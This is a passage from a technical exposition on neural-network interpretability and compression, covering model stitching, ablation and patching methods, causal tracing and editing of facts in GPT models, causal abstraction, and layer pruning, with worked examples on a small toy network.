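The weights of both networks stay fixed, and only the connecting map T is trained, usually to make the combined network do the task well. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the idea in 2015. According to Belrose and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that a linear map plus a constant is enough to join independently trained networks with minimal loss of performance. The tuned lens is a stitch within one model, from a middle layer directly to the output matrix.

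The two small networks for "exactly one" show how it works. Call the example network A, with hidden values (z1, z2, z3), and the network that compares its inputs B, with hidden values (a1, a2) and the head a1 + a2. From A to B, use the map

T(z) = (z3 − z2, z1 − z2 − z3)

and from B to A, use

S(a) = (a1 + a2, 0, 0)

| Input | A's hidden values | T, passed to B's head | B's hidden values | S, passed to A's head |
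|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Both stitched networks output 0, 1, 1 and 0, so stitching succeeds perfectly in each direction.

### Does a working stitch mean the same representation?

One network can use another's representation even if the two networks don't represent the same things. In the table, network A distinguishes (0,0) from (1,1), and network B does not. The stitch from B to A still works because A's head needs only information about whether exactly one input is 1.

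The stitched head may even receive combinations of values that never occur in its original model. The map S′(a) = (3·(a1 + a2), a1 + a2, 0) also gives the right outputs, but for the input (0,1) it passes (3, 1, 0) to A's head. A never produces this combination, since z1 = 3 requires z2 = 2. Training T only on the task does not rule out such a solution.

At the last layer, stitching proves no more than a linear probe does. Suppose B's head is a final set of weights, U·v + c, with one row of U for each class and no row that is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any linear probe W·z + b on A's representation, there is a map T with

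U·T(z) + c = W·z + b

The stitched network can therefore do at least as well on the training task as the best linear probe. But a linear probe can do well even on layers that have learned nothing. In Alain and Bengio's digit network, probes on layers with random weights had an error of only 2%. Joining those layers to the last layer of a trained digit classifier could give about the same error.

A cut near the start of B creates the opposite problem, because the head then performs most of B's computation. If the cut is at B's input, g_B is all of B, and the stitch succeeds as long as T can recover the image from A's representation. High accuracy is evidence of what A has learned only if an untrained version of A, joined to the head by the same kind of map, does clearly worse.

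The case for shared representations is stronger when T has less freedom. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that networks trained on similar tasks have to learn similar distinctions, and that their representations share a geometry even when their coordinates differ. One method in the thesis describes each input by the angles between its vector and the vectors of a fixed set of shared examples. Rotating or rescaling all the vectors leaves these angles unchanged. If two networks differ only in those ways, a head that uses the angles can work with either, and no T has to be trained on the task.

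Networks A and B fail this stricter test, because the vectors for (0,1) and (1,0) are 45 degrees apart in A and 90 degrees apart in B. The two networks also show a limit of the argument from shared tasks, since their task forces them to share only the distinction between one active input and none or two.

Another strict test is to train T to reproduce the other network's hidden values, as Yom Din and colleagues did between layers, instead of training it on the task. From A to B, the fit is perfect, with an R² of 1. From B to A, the best linear map explains only 20% of the variance, because it must send (0,0) and (1,1) to the same point, halfway between their true values. This test can be too strict for some purposes, because it also penalises the loss of values like z3 that the head ignores. That loss doesn't matter for reusing A's head on B's representation, but it does matter for reusing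 A's probe for "both inputs are 1", because B's representation lacks the information the probe needs.

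## Changing the representation: ablation and patching

Probes and stitched heads show what someone could do with an internal representation. To find out what the network's own head does with it, researchers change part of z and run g on the result. They replace that part either with a value that carries no information about the input (ablation) or with the value it has for another input (patching).

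### Three ways to remove a unit

Zero ablation sets a unit to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average, and resampling ablation gives it the value it has on another input, drawn at random. In the example network, z2 has an average of 1/4 and the head is z1 − 2·z2, so the first two methods give these outputs:

| Input | Original output | Output with z2 = 0 | Output with z2 = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
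| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The mean squared errors are

zero: (0² + 0² + 0² + 2²) / 4 = 1.0

mean: (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) / 4 = 0.75

With resampling, the output is off by 2 whenever the new value of z2 differs from the old one. The chance of this is 3/4 for the input (1,1) and 1/4 for each of the other three, so the error is

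resampling: (3/4 · 2² + 3 · 1/4 · 2²) / 4 = 1.5

The same calculation for the other units gives:

| Removed | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| z2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| z3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z1 and z2 together | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Zero ablation makes z1 look more important than z2, while mean ablation and resampling reverse the order. Part of the reason is that 0 is not a neutral value for z1, whose average is 1. In an extreme case, a unit always has the value 5 and the head subtracts 5. Setting this unit to zero makes every output wrong, although the unit carries no information. Mean ablation and resampling leave the outputs unchanged.

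Transformers have a similar problem because all their parts share one residual stream. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), setting even an irrelevant part to zero can push later, relevant parts outside their usual range. To maintain good performance, the paper's method had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

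### Damage from the replacement value

Setting z2 to zero on the input (1,1) gives (2, 0, 1), the combination that h never produces, so the error of 2 reflects how the head responds to values never tested in training. The other two methods also create impossible combinations, mean ablation for all four inputs and resampling in 3/8 of cases.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two causes of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the head needed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the head treat the input as a different one or present it with contradictory information. To measure importance, they want as little spoofing as possible, so they choose the constant that does the least damage:

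a* = the value a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the original output

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. If the replacement is random, its average loss is an average over the losses of constants, and no constant has a lower loss than a*. Any additional loss from zero, mean or resampling ablation must therefore be due to spoofing.

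For z2 in the example network, a constant a gives an error of

0.75 + 4·(a − 1/4)²

so the best constant is the mean. Half of the resampling error of 1.5 is spoofing by this definition. The best constant depends on the measure of loss, however. If one averages the absolute errors instead of their squares, zero does better than the mean, at 0.5 against 0.75.

Li and Janson tested their method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and feedforward layer in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation produced 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the loss measured with the older methods came from the values they substituted for the component's output.

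A common alternative takes the replacement from a nearly identical sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context consistent. Optimal ablation ranked the components much as this method did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation also works for tasks where nobody can construct such sentences.

Even the best constant may produce an unnatural representation. In the example network, z1 determines z2, so any replacement that changes z2 alone creates an impossible combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often move representations away from those that occur naturally. Some patching experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

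### Replacing part of z with its value on another input

In patching, the replacement values carry information about a chosen second input. For example, suppose the network runs on (1,1), where it outputs 0, and the replacement values come from running it on (0,1), where it outputs 1.

| Values taken from (0, 1) | Resulting z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | 0 |
| z1 | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |
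| z2 | (2, 0, 1) | 2 |
| z3 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| z1 and z2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The last row would come out the same way in any network. If x′ is the second input, replacing all of z gives

g(h(x′)) = f(x′)

at every valid cut, so this result cannot show where the network computes anything. In a transformer, the same holds for replacing the residual stream at all positions after any block. Only partial replacements are informative. Here, they show that the change from 0 to 1 needs both z1 and z2, and that z3 plays no part. Neither z1 nor z2 alone moves the output towards the right answer, because the two have to change together.

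### Where a language model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

- The clean run uses the normal text, and the researchers record all the internal values.
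- The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the right answer.
- The restored run adds the same noise but puts back one clean vector, at one token and one layer. The later layers then continue from there.

Let P, P_c and P_r be the probabilities of the correct answer in these runs. Then

total effect = P − P_c

indirect effect = P_r − P_c

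A large indirect effect means that a single clean vector recovers much of the answer.

The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. A strong effect at the end of the sentence, just before the prediction, was expected, since the answer has to be there by then. The effect at the subject's last token was a new discovery, because it occurs in the middle layers, often several words before the answer.

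The researchers then restored the outputs of the blocks' feedforward and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the feedforward outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence.

In a further test, the researchers restored a clean vector but kept that token's feedforward outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern. This test is better evidence than a single restoration because it shows that the early vectors act through the later feedforward layers. The researchers concluded that middle feedforward layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention then copies to the end of the sentence.

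"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also introduces ROME, an editing method that changes one feedforward layer's weights so that the model associates a subject with a new fact. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Editing works in other layers too

ROME's success seems to confirm that the facts are in the layers that causal tracing identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where the editing methods usually work. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and measured how much the probability of the new, false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

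Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits were not generally more successful at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

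These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject, which closely resembles the tracing experiment.

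Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Later layers add to what earlier ones have written, so an edit at one layer may outweigh facts recalled at others. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle feedforward layers could store a given fact. If so, a successful edit at the traced layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there, since edits at other layers would have succeeded too.

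### Damage and function

Damage from removing a unit doesn't show that the unit does the job that went wrong. In the example network, removing z1 and z2 together does less damage than removing either alone, whichever method one uses. With mean ablation, the errors are 0.5 for z1, 0.75 for z2 and 0.25 for both. Much of the damage from removing one unit comes from the other unit's contribution, which is no longer cancelled. The single ablations show that the head depends on each unit, but they don't show that z2, for example, detects "exactly one", and in fact it detects whether both inputs are 1.

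A unit may matter even if removing it causes no damage, because another part can take over. Suppose the network had a second copy of z2, called c2, and the head computed z1 − 2·max(z2, c2). Setting either copy to zero would change nothing, although the network needs one of them. Setting both to zero would give the same error of 1.0 as before.

In a language model, the backup can be a later layer that becomes active only after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a small model. A component outputs x = u, where u depends on the input, and a later part adds f:

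y = x + f

In the self-repair case, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and it becomes u if anyone changes x. In the erasure case, f is always −x. Take u = 3:

| | y normally | y with x = 0 | y with x = 0 and f held at its normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both cases. In the first, x normally supplies the whole answer, while in the second, the later part always cancels x. Ablating x while holding f fixed lowers the output by 3 in both cases, which shows that x has a direct effect but doesn't distinguish self-repair from erasure. Distinguishing them requires looking at what f adds in the normal run. The paper reports that these simple circuits are surprisingly good models of what happens in real language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*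 (2024) is a later study of the same phenomenon.

### Erasing a concept

Researchers can also ablate a concept instead of a unit. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2021, called amnesic probing. Researchers remove the directions from which a linear probe can read the concept, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. Unlike a probe alone, this tests whether the head uses the concept.

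In the example network, a linear probe can read "exactly one" from the hidden layer with an R² of 1. Mean-ablating z2 reduces the probe's R² to 0, because z1 and z3 have the same averages whether the answer is yes or no. The head's error rises to 0.75, so the head was using what the ablation removed. But the layer still contains the concept, because the answer is yes exactly when z1 is 1, and a nonlinear head could compute the answer from that.

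Erasing x1 gives a misleading result. Its concept vector, the difference between the two groups' averages, is d = (1, 0.5, 1). To make the averages equal, subtract from each z its component along d, measured from the overall average m = (1, 0.25, 0.5):

z′ = z − d · ((z − m) · d) / (d · d)

For the input (1,1), this changes (2, 1, 1) to about (1.17, 0.58, 0.17). No linear probe can now do better than guessing at x1. The head still outputs 1.17 − 2 · 0.58 ≈ 0, and its outputs for the other three inputs are also unchanged. The network does use x1, since changing x1 flips every answer. The ablation misses this because, as with the TCAV score, the direction captures only the average effect of x1, which is zero.

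A change in behaviour can mislead as well, because the erased directions may also carry other information. Researchers often remove the same number of random directions and compare the effects. This shows whether removing arbitrary directions would have had the same effect, but it can't separate the concept from others that vary with it.

### Patches that open a dormant route

Researchers often patch a direction, meaning a combination of units, rather than individual units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by training a rotation of the coordinates of z until patching a few of the new coordinates produces the desired outputs. The head's weights stay fixed, but the resulting patch may work through a route in the head that the model doesn't normally use.

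Makelov, Lange and colleagues constructed such a case, and we can build a similar one in the example network by adding a fourth unit, z4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), and adding 2·z4 to the output. The new unit is 0 for all four inputs, so the network's outputs stay the same. If we use only the inputs with x2 = 0, the output equals x1. Patching z3 alone then has no effect because the head doesn't use it, and patching z4 alone has no effect because z4 is always 0.

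The equal mixture of z3 and z4 behaves differently. Patching this direction from (1,0) into (0,0) raises both units by 1/2, so the output rises by 2 · 1/2 = 1, as it should. Patching it from (0,0) into (1,0) lowers the output from 1 to 0. The patch succeeds every time, but it doesn't act through z1, which the network actually uses. Instead, z3 only supplies the information about x1, and the otherwise unused z4 produces the change in output.

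Wu and colleagues replied that a patch is not wrong just because it includes a direction that the head ignores. The example network supports this point. The representations of (0,0) and (1,0) differ by (1, 0, 1), which includes the unused z3. Patching along that direction turns one natural representation into the other, and the output changes through z1. The two groups also disagreed about how often dormant routes cause problems in practice.

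Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this measurable by planting hidden routes in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The routes did not change the models' behaviour on any test sentence. The researchers could switch them off to see which patches stopped working. In one task, the models had to choose between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". In this task, when DAS was trained on models with hidden routes whose activity was visible in single units, 81% to 100% of its successful patches got more than half of their effect from the routes.

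Two common measures of how far a patched representation is from natural ones did not reveal the problem, and did worse than chance on the pronoun task in every model. Liu and Chen's own test reruns the head while keeping each later unit within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when hidden routes drove single units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

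In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on such out-of-range activity, which favours the view that dormant routes are rare. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception when the researchers barred DAS from the direction known to carry the relevant information and from the directions in which the representations vary most. About 30% of the patches that still made verbs agree with their subjects relied on out-of-range activity. The low figures for the other models don't rule out routes that keep every unit in range, because the test often misses them.

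Researchers can also train the patches differently. The 2025 paper on divergent representations added a penalty for moving away from natural representations. In synthetic tasks, a version of the penalty that targeted the relevant directions improved performance on unfamiliar data. When Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted routes fell from nearly all to under 5%. But DAS still produced false successes when they barred it from using the real direction.

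### Can any network match any algorithm?

Some researchers use patching to test whether a network follows a whole algorithm. Suppose someone proposes that a network computes "exactly one" by storing x1 in a variable v and then combining v with x2. One can replace v in the algorithm with its value for another input and calculate the new answer. If the network works this way, patching the matching part of z in the same way should give the same answer. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of such matches. The usual score is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

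The variable may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that puts z into new coordinates, and patch one or more of those. DAS uses rotations. The theory itself allows any invertible function, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test empty. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network, provided that:

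- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always have different representations at every layer;
- every answer is reachable from some representation at every layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues' later theorem about language models supports the second condition, and the others are also plausible for large models. The proof works because each representation identifies its input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variable from z and store it in one coordinate, while the other coordinates keep a record of the input. A swap then often produces a combination of coordinates that no input gives. The map is unrestricted on such combinations, so it can send them to any representation from which the head gives the required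 answer.

The example network shows how the map can do the work. Use the new coordinates

(z3, z1 − z3, z2 − ReLU(z1 − 1))

For the four inputs, these coordinates equal (x1, x2, 0). For the input (0,1), changing the first coordinate to 1 gives (1, 1, 0). The inverse map turns this into z = (2, 1, 1), and the head outputs 0, as the algorithm requires. Every other swap works too, so v appears to be in z3, a unit that the head ignores. But the inverse map also recalculates z1 and z2 to fit the new x1, which the network's first layer normally does. No linear map could pass all these tests, because the same change in v has to raise the output when x2 is 0 and lower it when x2 is 1.

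Sutter and Minder's group also trained such maps. A flexible map reached over 80% agreement on a small network with random weights when the task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, it reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to full agreement only with the fully trained model. Flexible maps therefore share a problem with powerful probes, which is that they can score well even when the model cannot do the task.

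The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it works on new data. For one proposed algorithm, the trained maps stayed near 50% agreement. In the name task, trained maps failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. In reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that the network does implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives real control over its outputs. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations, and that a map tailored to known inputs is unlikely to help with that. Restricting the maps, for example to linear ones, is reasonable if it leads to better predictions. How strict the limit should be may depend on the network and the task.

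### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that restricting the maps to linear ones is not enough. The method needs one direction that separates two groups of inputs and another that changes the output when the representation is shifted along it. If the groups are compact and far enough apart, an invertible linear map can link the two directions, even if the model never links them itself. A patch then reads from the first direction and acts on the second. Unlike a dormant route, the second direction may be active in normal use.

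The researchers first tested an absurd rule on Pythia-1B, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The model doesn't follow this rule, but they found patches that made it appear to. The patches used maps that combined a rotation with an unrestricted linear change of only two coordinates.

The second test used a plausible rule, that Llama 3.1 8B might store whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, removing the carry should change the answer to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations alone, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. The researchers then moved representations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving between the two groups did not change the answer. The answer changed by 10 only along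 the other diagonal. By contrast, in subject-verb agreement, which the model really does perform, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produced its own kind of verb.

They then removed both coordinates from the representation. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The coordinates were enough to control the answer, but the model could add almost as well without them. The researchers call this strong evidence that the model doesn't use them, though not proof, since later layers might have compensated.

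## Compressing a network by removing units or layers

Ablation removes part of a representation for the length of a test. Compression removes it for good, to make the network smaller or faster. Leino and colleagues define slice compression as

f_M(x) = g(h(x) * M)

where M is a list with a 0 or a 1 for each unit, and * multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A unit with a 1 keeps its value, and a unit with a 0 always passes 0 to the head. Since 0 times any weight is 0, one can then delete the unit along with all the weights that lead into and out of it.

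In the example network, M = (1, 1, 0) removes z3 and leaves every output unchanged, because the head multiplies z3 by zero. The network shrinks from 12 parameters (two weights and a bias for each hidden unit, plus three output weights) to 8. Zero-ablating z2 instead, with M = (1, 0, 1), makes the output for (1,1) wrong. A unit with the same nonzero value for every input can also be removed without changing the outputs, if its constant contribution is first added to the next layer's biases.

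### Experts for one class

Leino and colleagues used slice compression to test whether a few units are enough to recognise one kind of object. They used the same layer of VGG16 as in their test of switching off units, and again ranked its 4,096 units by influence, averaged over a class's images. They kept the α units with the most positive influence and the β units with the most negative, and set the rest to zero. The compressed network classifies an image as belonging to the class if that class gets the highest of the 1,000 scores, and as not belonging otherwise.

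Recall is the share of the class's images that get a yes, and precision is the share of yes answers that are right. Leino and colleagues call a compressed network an expert if it has higher recall than the original and similar or better precision. The example network shows why both measures matter. Suppose we keep only z1, the unit with positive influence, and count any output above 0.5 as a yes. Both inputs with exactly one 1 still get a yes, so recall is 1. But (1,1) also gets a yes, so precision is only 2/3.

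The researchers built experts for five randomly chosen classes. For comparison, they also ranked the units by average activation.

| Class | Recall, original network | Recall, units chosen by influence | Recall, units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

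Precision was 1.0 in every case. The best experts used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% matched the original network. With activation, matching the original took at least half the units, and experts with about 1% of the units recognised none of the images.

The advantage of influence over activation is fairly convincing, because the table gives the best result for each ranking. The advantage over the original network is less certain, because Leino and colleagues tried many values of α and β, picked those with the best recall, and report no separate images for the final measurement. One of the settings keeps every unit, so on the same images the best setting can't do worse than the original. Lundstrom and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the units that mattered least for lemons. A rise from 0.14 to 0.71 is also probably too large to be luck, though five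 classes out of 1,000 is a small sample.

The perfect precision is also surprising. The original network missed 86% of the chainsaws, so it must have assigned them to other classes, which lowers those classes' precision. If five random classes have no such errors, the test may have included few images that the network tends to confuse with them. An expert that accepts more chainsaws might also accept more lawnmowers, and only a test with many similar objects would detect this.

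### What the smaller layer saves

Suppose an expert keeps 41 of the 4,096 units (1%). The previous layer supplies 25,088 values, and the next layer also has 4,096 units.

| Weights | Full layer | 41 units |
|---|---|---|
| Into the layer | 102,760,448 | 1,028,608 |
| Into the next layer | 16,777,216 | 167,936 |

This removes about 118 million of VGG16's 138 million parameters, or 86%. It saves much less time, because the network uses each deleted weight only once per image, while the unchanged convolutional layers before the cut apply each of their weights at many positions. The expert is also limited to one question, while the original network distinguishes 1,000 classes.

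### Removing whole layers

With two cuts, a network has three parts, f = g ∘ m ∘ h. Removing the middle part leaves

g ∘ h

Removing a layer only works if the head g can use what h then produces. Removing the hidden layer of the example network would give the head two numbers instead of the three it takes. Even if the layer's input and output have the same length, they can use different coordinates. In a transformer, however, a block computes m(z) = z + F(z), so its input and output both belong to the residual stream. Removing the block has the same effect as setting F(z) to zero.

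Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that removal should do little harm where the stream hardly changes. To find such places, they compared the vector z before a run of layers with the vector z′ after it, at the last token of a text:

d = (1/π) · arccos( (z · z′) / (|z| · |z′|) )

The distance d is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for opposite ones. For z = (3, 4) and z′ = (4, 3), the fraction is 24/25 and d is about 0.09. To remove a given number of layers, the researchers chose the run of that length with the smallest average distance. They then trained the shortened model briefly on ordinary web text, a step they call healing.

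On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, accuracy held steady and then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. It fell once 45% to 55% of the layers were gone in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. After healing, removing the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well as choosing layers by distance.

The deeper layers still contributed to the model's performance. The error in predicting the next token rose steadily with every layer removed, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell as soon as any layers were gone. The researchers considered whether deeper layers might be needed for reasoning, or whenever a model writes many tokens before answering. Llama-2-70B kept its score on a version of MMLU in which it wrote out its reasoning first, which favoured the first explanation. But this was a weak test, since even the full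 model did worse with written reasoning (about 43%) than without it (about 69%).

### Which abilities fail first

Later work found that removing layers also harms long answers from models trained to reason at length. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) let two such models write between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning about hard maths and science problems. Normally, more reasoning leads to more correct answers. Qwen3-8B largely kept this benefit after losing one layer, but with two or three layers gone, its accuracy dropped sharply and hardly improved with more tokens, even though its MMLU score declined only gradually. The other model, s1.1-7B, did badly after losing a single layer. It often got stuck in loops, and in one answer it kept repeating that 17 divides 83521 − 17.

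Loops don't explain all of the damage. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so loops could not have caused the errors. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered its accuracy. In longer answers, pruned models set up word problems correctly but made mistakes such as 32 × 6 = 364. Removing one layer of Qwen2.5-7B made it much more likely to write code with unmatched parentheses. Pruning harmed summaries of news articles much less.

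In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) measured six abilities in four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers, then retrained the models on 4.48 million tokens. The table shows the range of scores across the four models, where 1 is each model's original score.

| Ability | After removal | After retraining |
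|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions correctly | 0.00–0.05 | 0.62–0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.00–0.07 | 0.29–0.58 |
| Valid structured data | 0.04–0.49 | 0.75–1.33 |
| Following instructions | 0.20–0.66 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 0.57–0.87 | 0.67–1.15 |
| Refusing only unsafe requests | 0.75–0.85 | 0.97–1.02 |

The last two rows look better than they are, because a model can earn some of the score by guessing. Llama-3.2-1B kept 0.76 of its original 32% knowledge score, which leaves about 24%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model had no measurable knowledge left. The refusal score averages how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it answers harmless ones, so a model that answers everything still scores 50%. The rate of refusing unsafe requests fell from 66–97% to 29–51%.

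### How far retraining restores them

Function calling recovered quickly, perhaps because much of the failure was in formatting. After the removal, only 6% of Llama's attempts were calls that a program could read. Maths recovered slowly and was still improving when training stopped. Llama's maths score was 38% of its original value after a million tokens of training and 58% after 4.48 million. Dhoka and colleagues note that their training data closely resembled the tests, so recovery on other tasks may be weaker.

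Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from models of up to 8 billion parameters, then retrained each model on answers written by its full version. With the best version of this retraining, Llama kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tasks but only 63% on tasks that require writing an answer. They then trained all the pruned models' weights on GSM8K's practice problems, which made the test more favourable. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model, and Qwen's from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

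Much more training may not be enough either. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, still failed to recover simple arithmetic after training on about 94 billion tokens, although its creators report stronger results after further stages of training. Shrestha's group and Wang's group both allow that large-scale retraining might restore reasoning, so their results show only what modest retraining can do.

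Removing layers makes a model moderately faster. According to Shrestha and colleagues, removing a quarter of a model's layers lets it produce text about 1.3 times as fast and reduces its memory use by 20% to 25%. Removing only two layers makes the original model 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast and preserves 85% to 90% of its performance.

### Redundant layers and idle layers

A layer that a model can lose without much harm may be idle, like z3, or redundant, like either of two copies of z2. Removing several layers at once can distinguish these cases. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, did this exhaustively. They divided four models into groups of one or two layers and scored about 53,000 shortened versions. Let c(S) be the rise in the model's loss after removing the set S of groups. The interaction between groups i and j is

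c({i, j}) − c({i}) − c({j})

For idle groups, all three terms would be zero. Each model had a few critical groups, usually among the first, and removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss). Among the other groups, the interaction was positive for nearby pairs and fell to about zero for pairs more than ten layers apart. Removing two neighbours therefore does more harm than you would expect from removing each alone, which is good evidence that they are redundant.

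For example, suppose the right answer is "Paris", but without two particular layers, the logit for "Rome" is 1 higher than the one for "Paris". Suppose also that each of these layers adds 2 to the logit for "Paris".

| Layers present | Lead of "Paris" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0.05 |
| Either one | 1 | 0.31 |
| Neither | −1 | 1.31 |

Removing one layer raises the loss by 0.26, and removing both raises it by 1.26. This can happen even if neither layer uses the other's results. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) similarly found that in real models, nearly all layers mattered for the current token, but computations in the second half of the layers depended very little on one another.

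The interactions also affect which layers to remove. When Su and colleagues removed four or more groups, the best selection always consisted of two or three separate runs of consecutive groups, and the best single run had 18% to 588% higher perplexity. When they repaired the gap with a linear map, the best selection was a single run, or a run and one other piece. The map uses the output of the last feedforward layer before the gap to approximate what the removed layers would have passed on. It can be merged into that layer's weights, so the model does not grow. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B without 12 of its 32 layers.

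| Selection | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full model | 13.7 |
| Best selection without repair | 84.2 |
| The same layers, with repair | 44.1 |
| Run whose input and output are most similar, with repair | 94.0 |
| Best selection with repair | 35.1 |

Choosing layers by similarity, as Gromov and colleagues did, works poorly here even with the repair. The output can still depend on a small change to the stream.

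### Keeping only the first part

For some purposes, the head is unnecessary. Search engines, for example, compare texts by turning each one into a single vector, called an embedding. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) describes how researchers build a system that produces embeddings from a language model. They discard the output layer, g, and keep everything before it, h. The vectors from h are poor embeddings at first, so researchers usually train h further.

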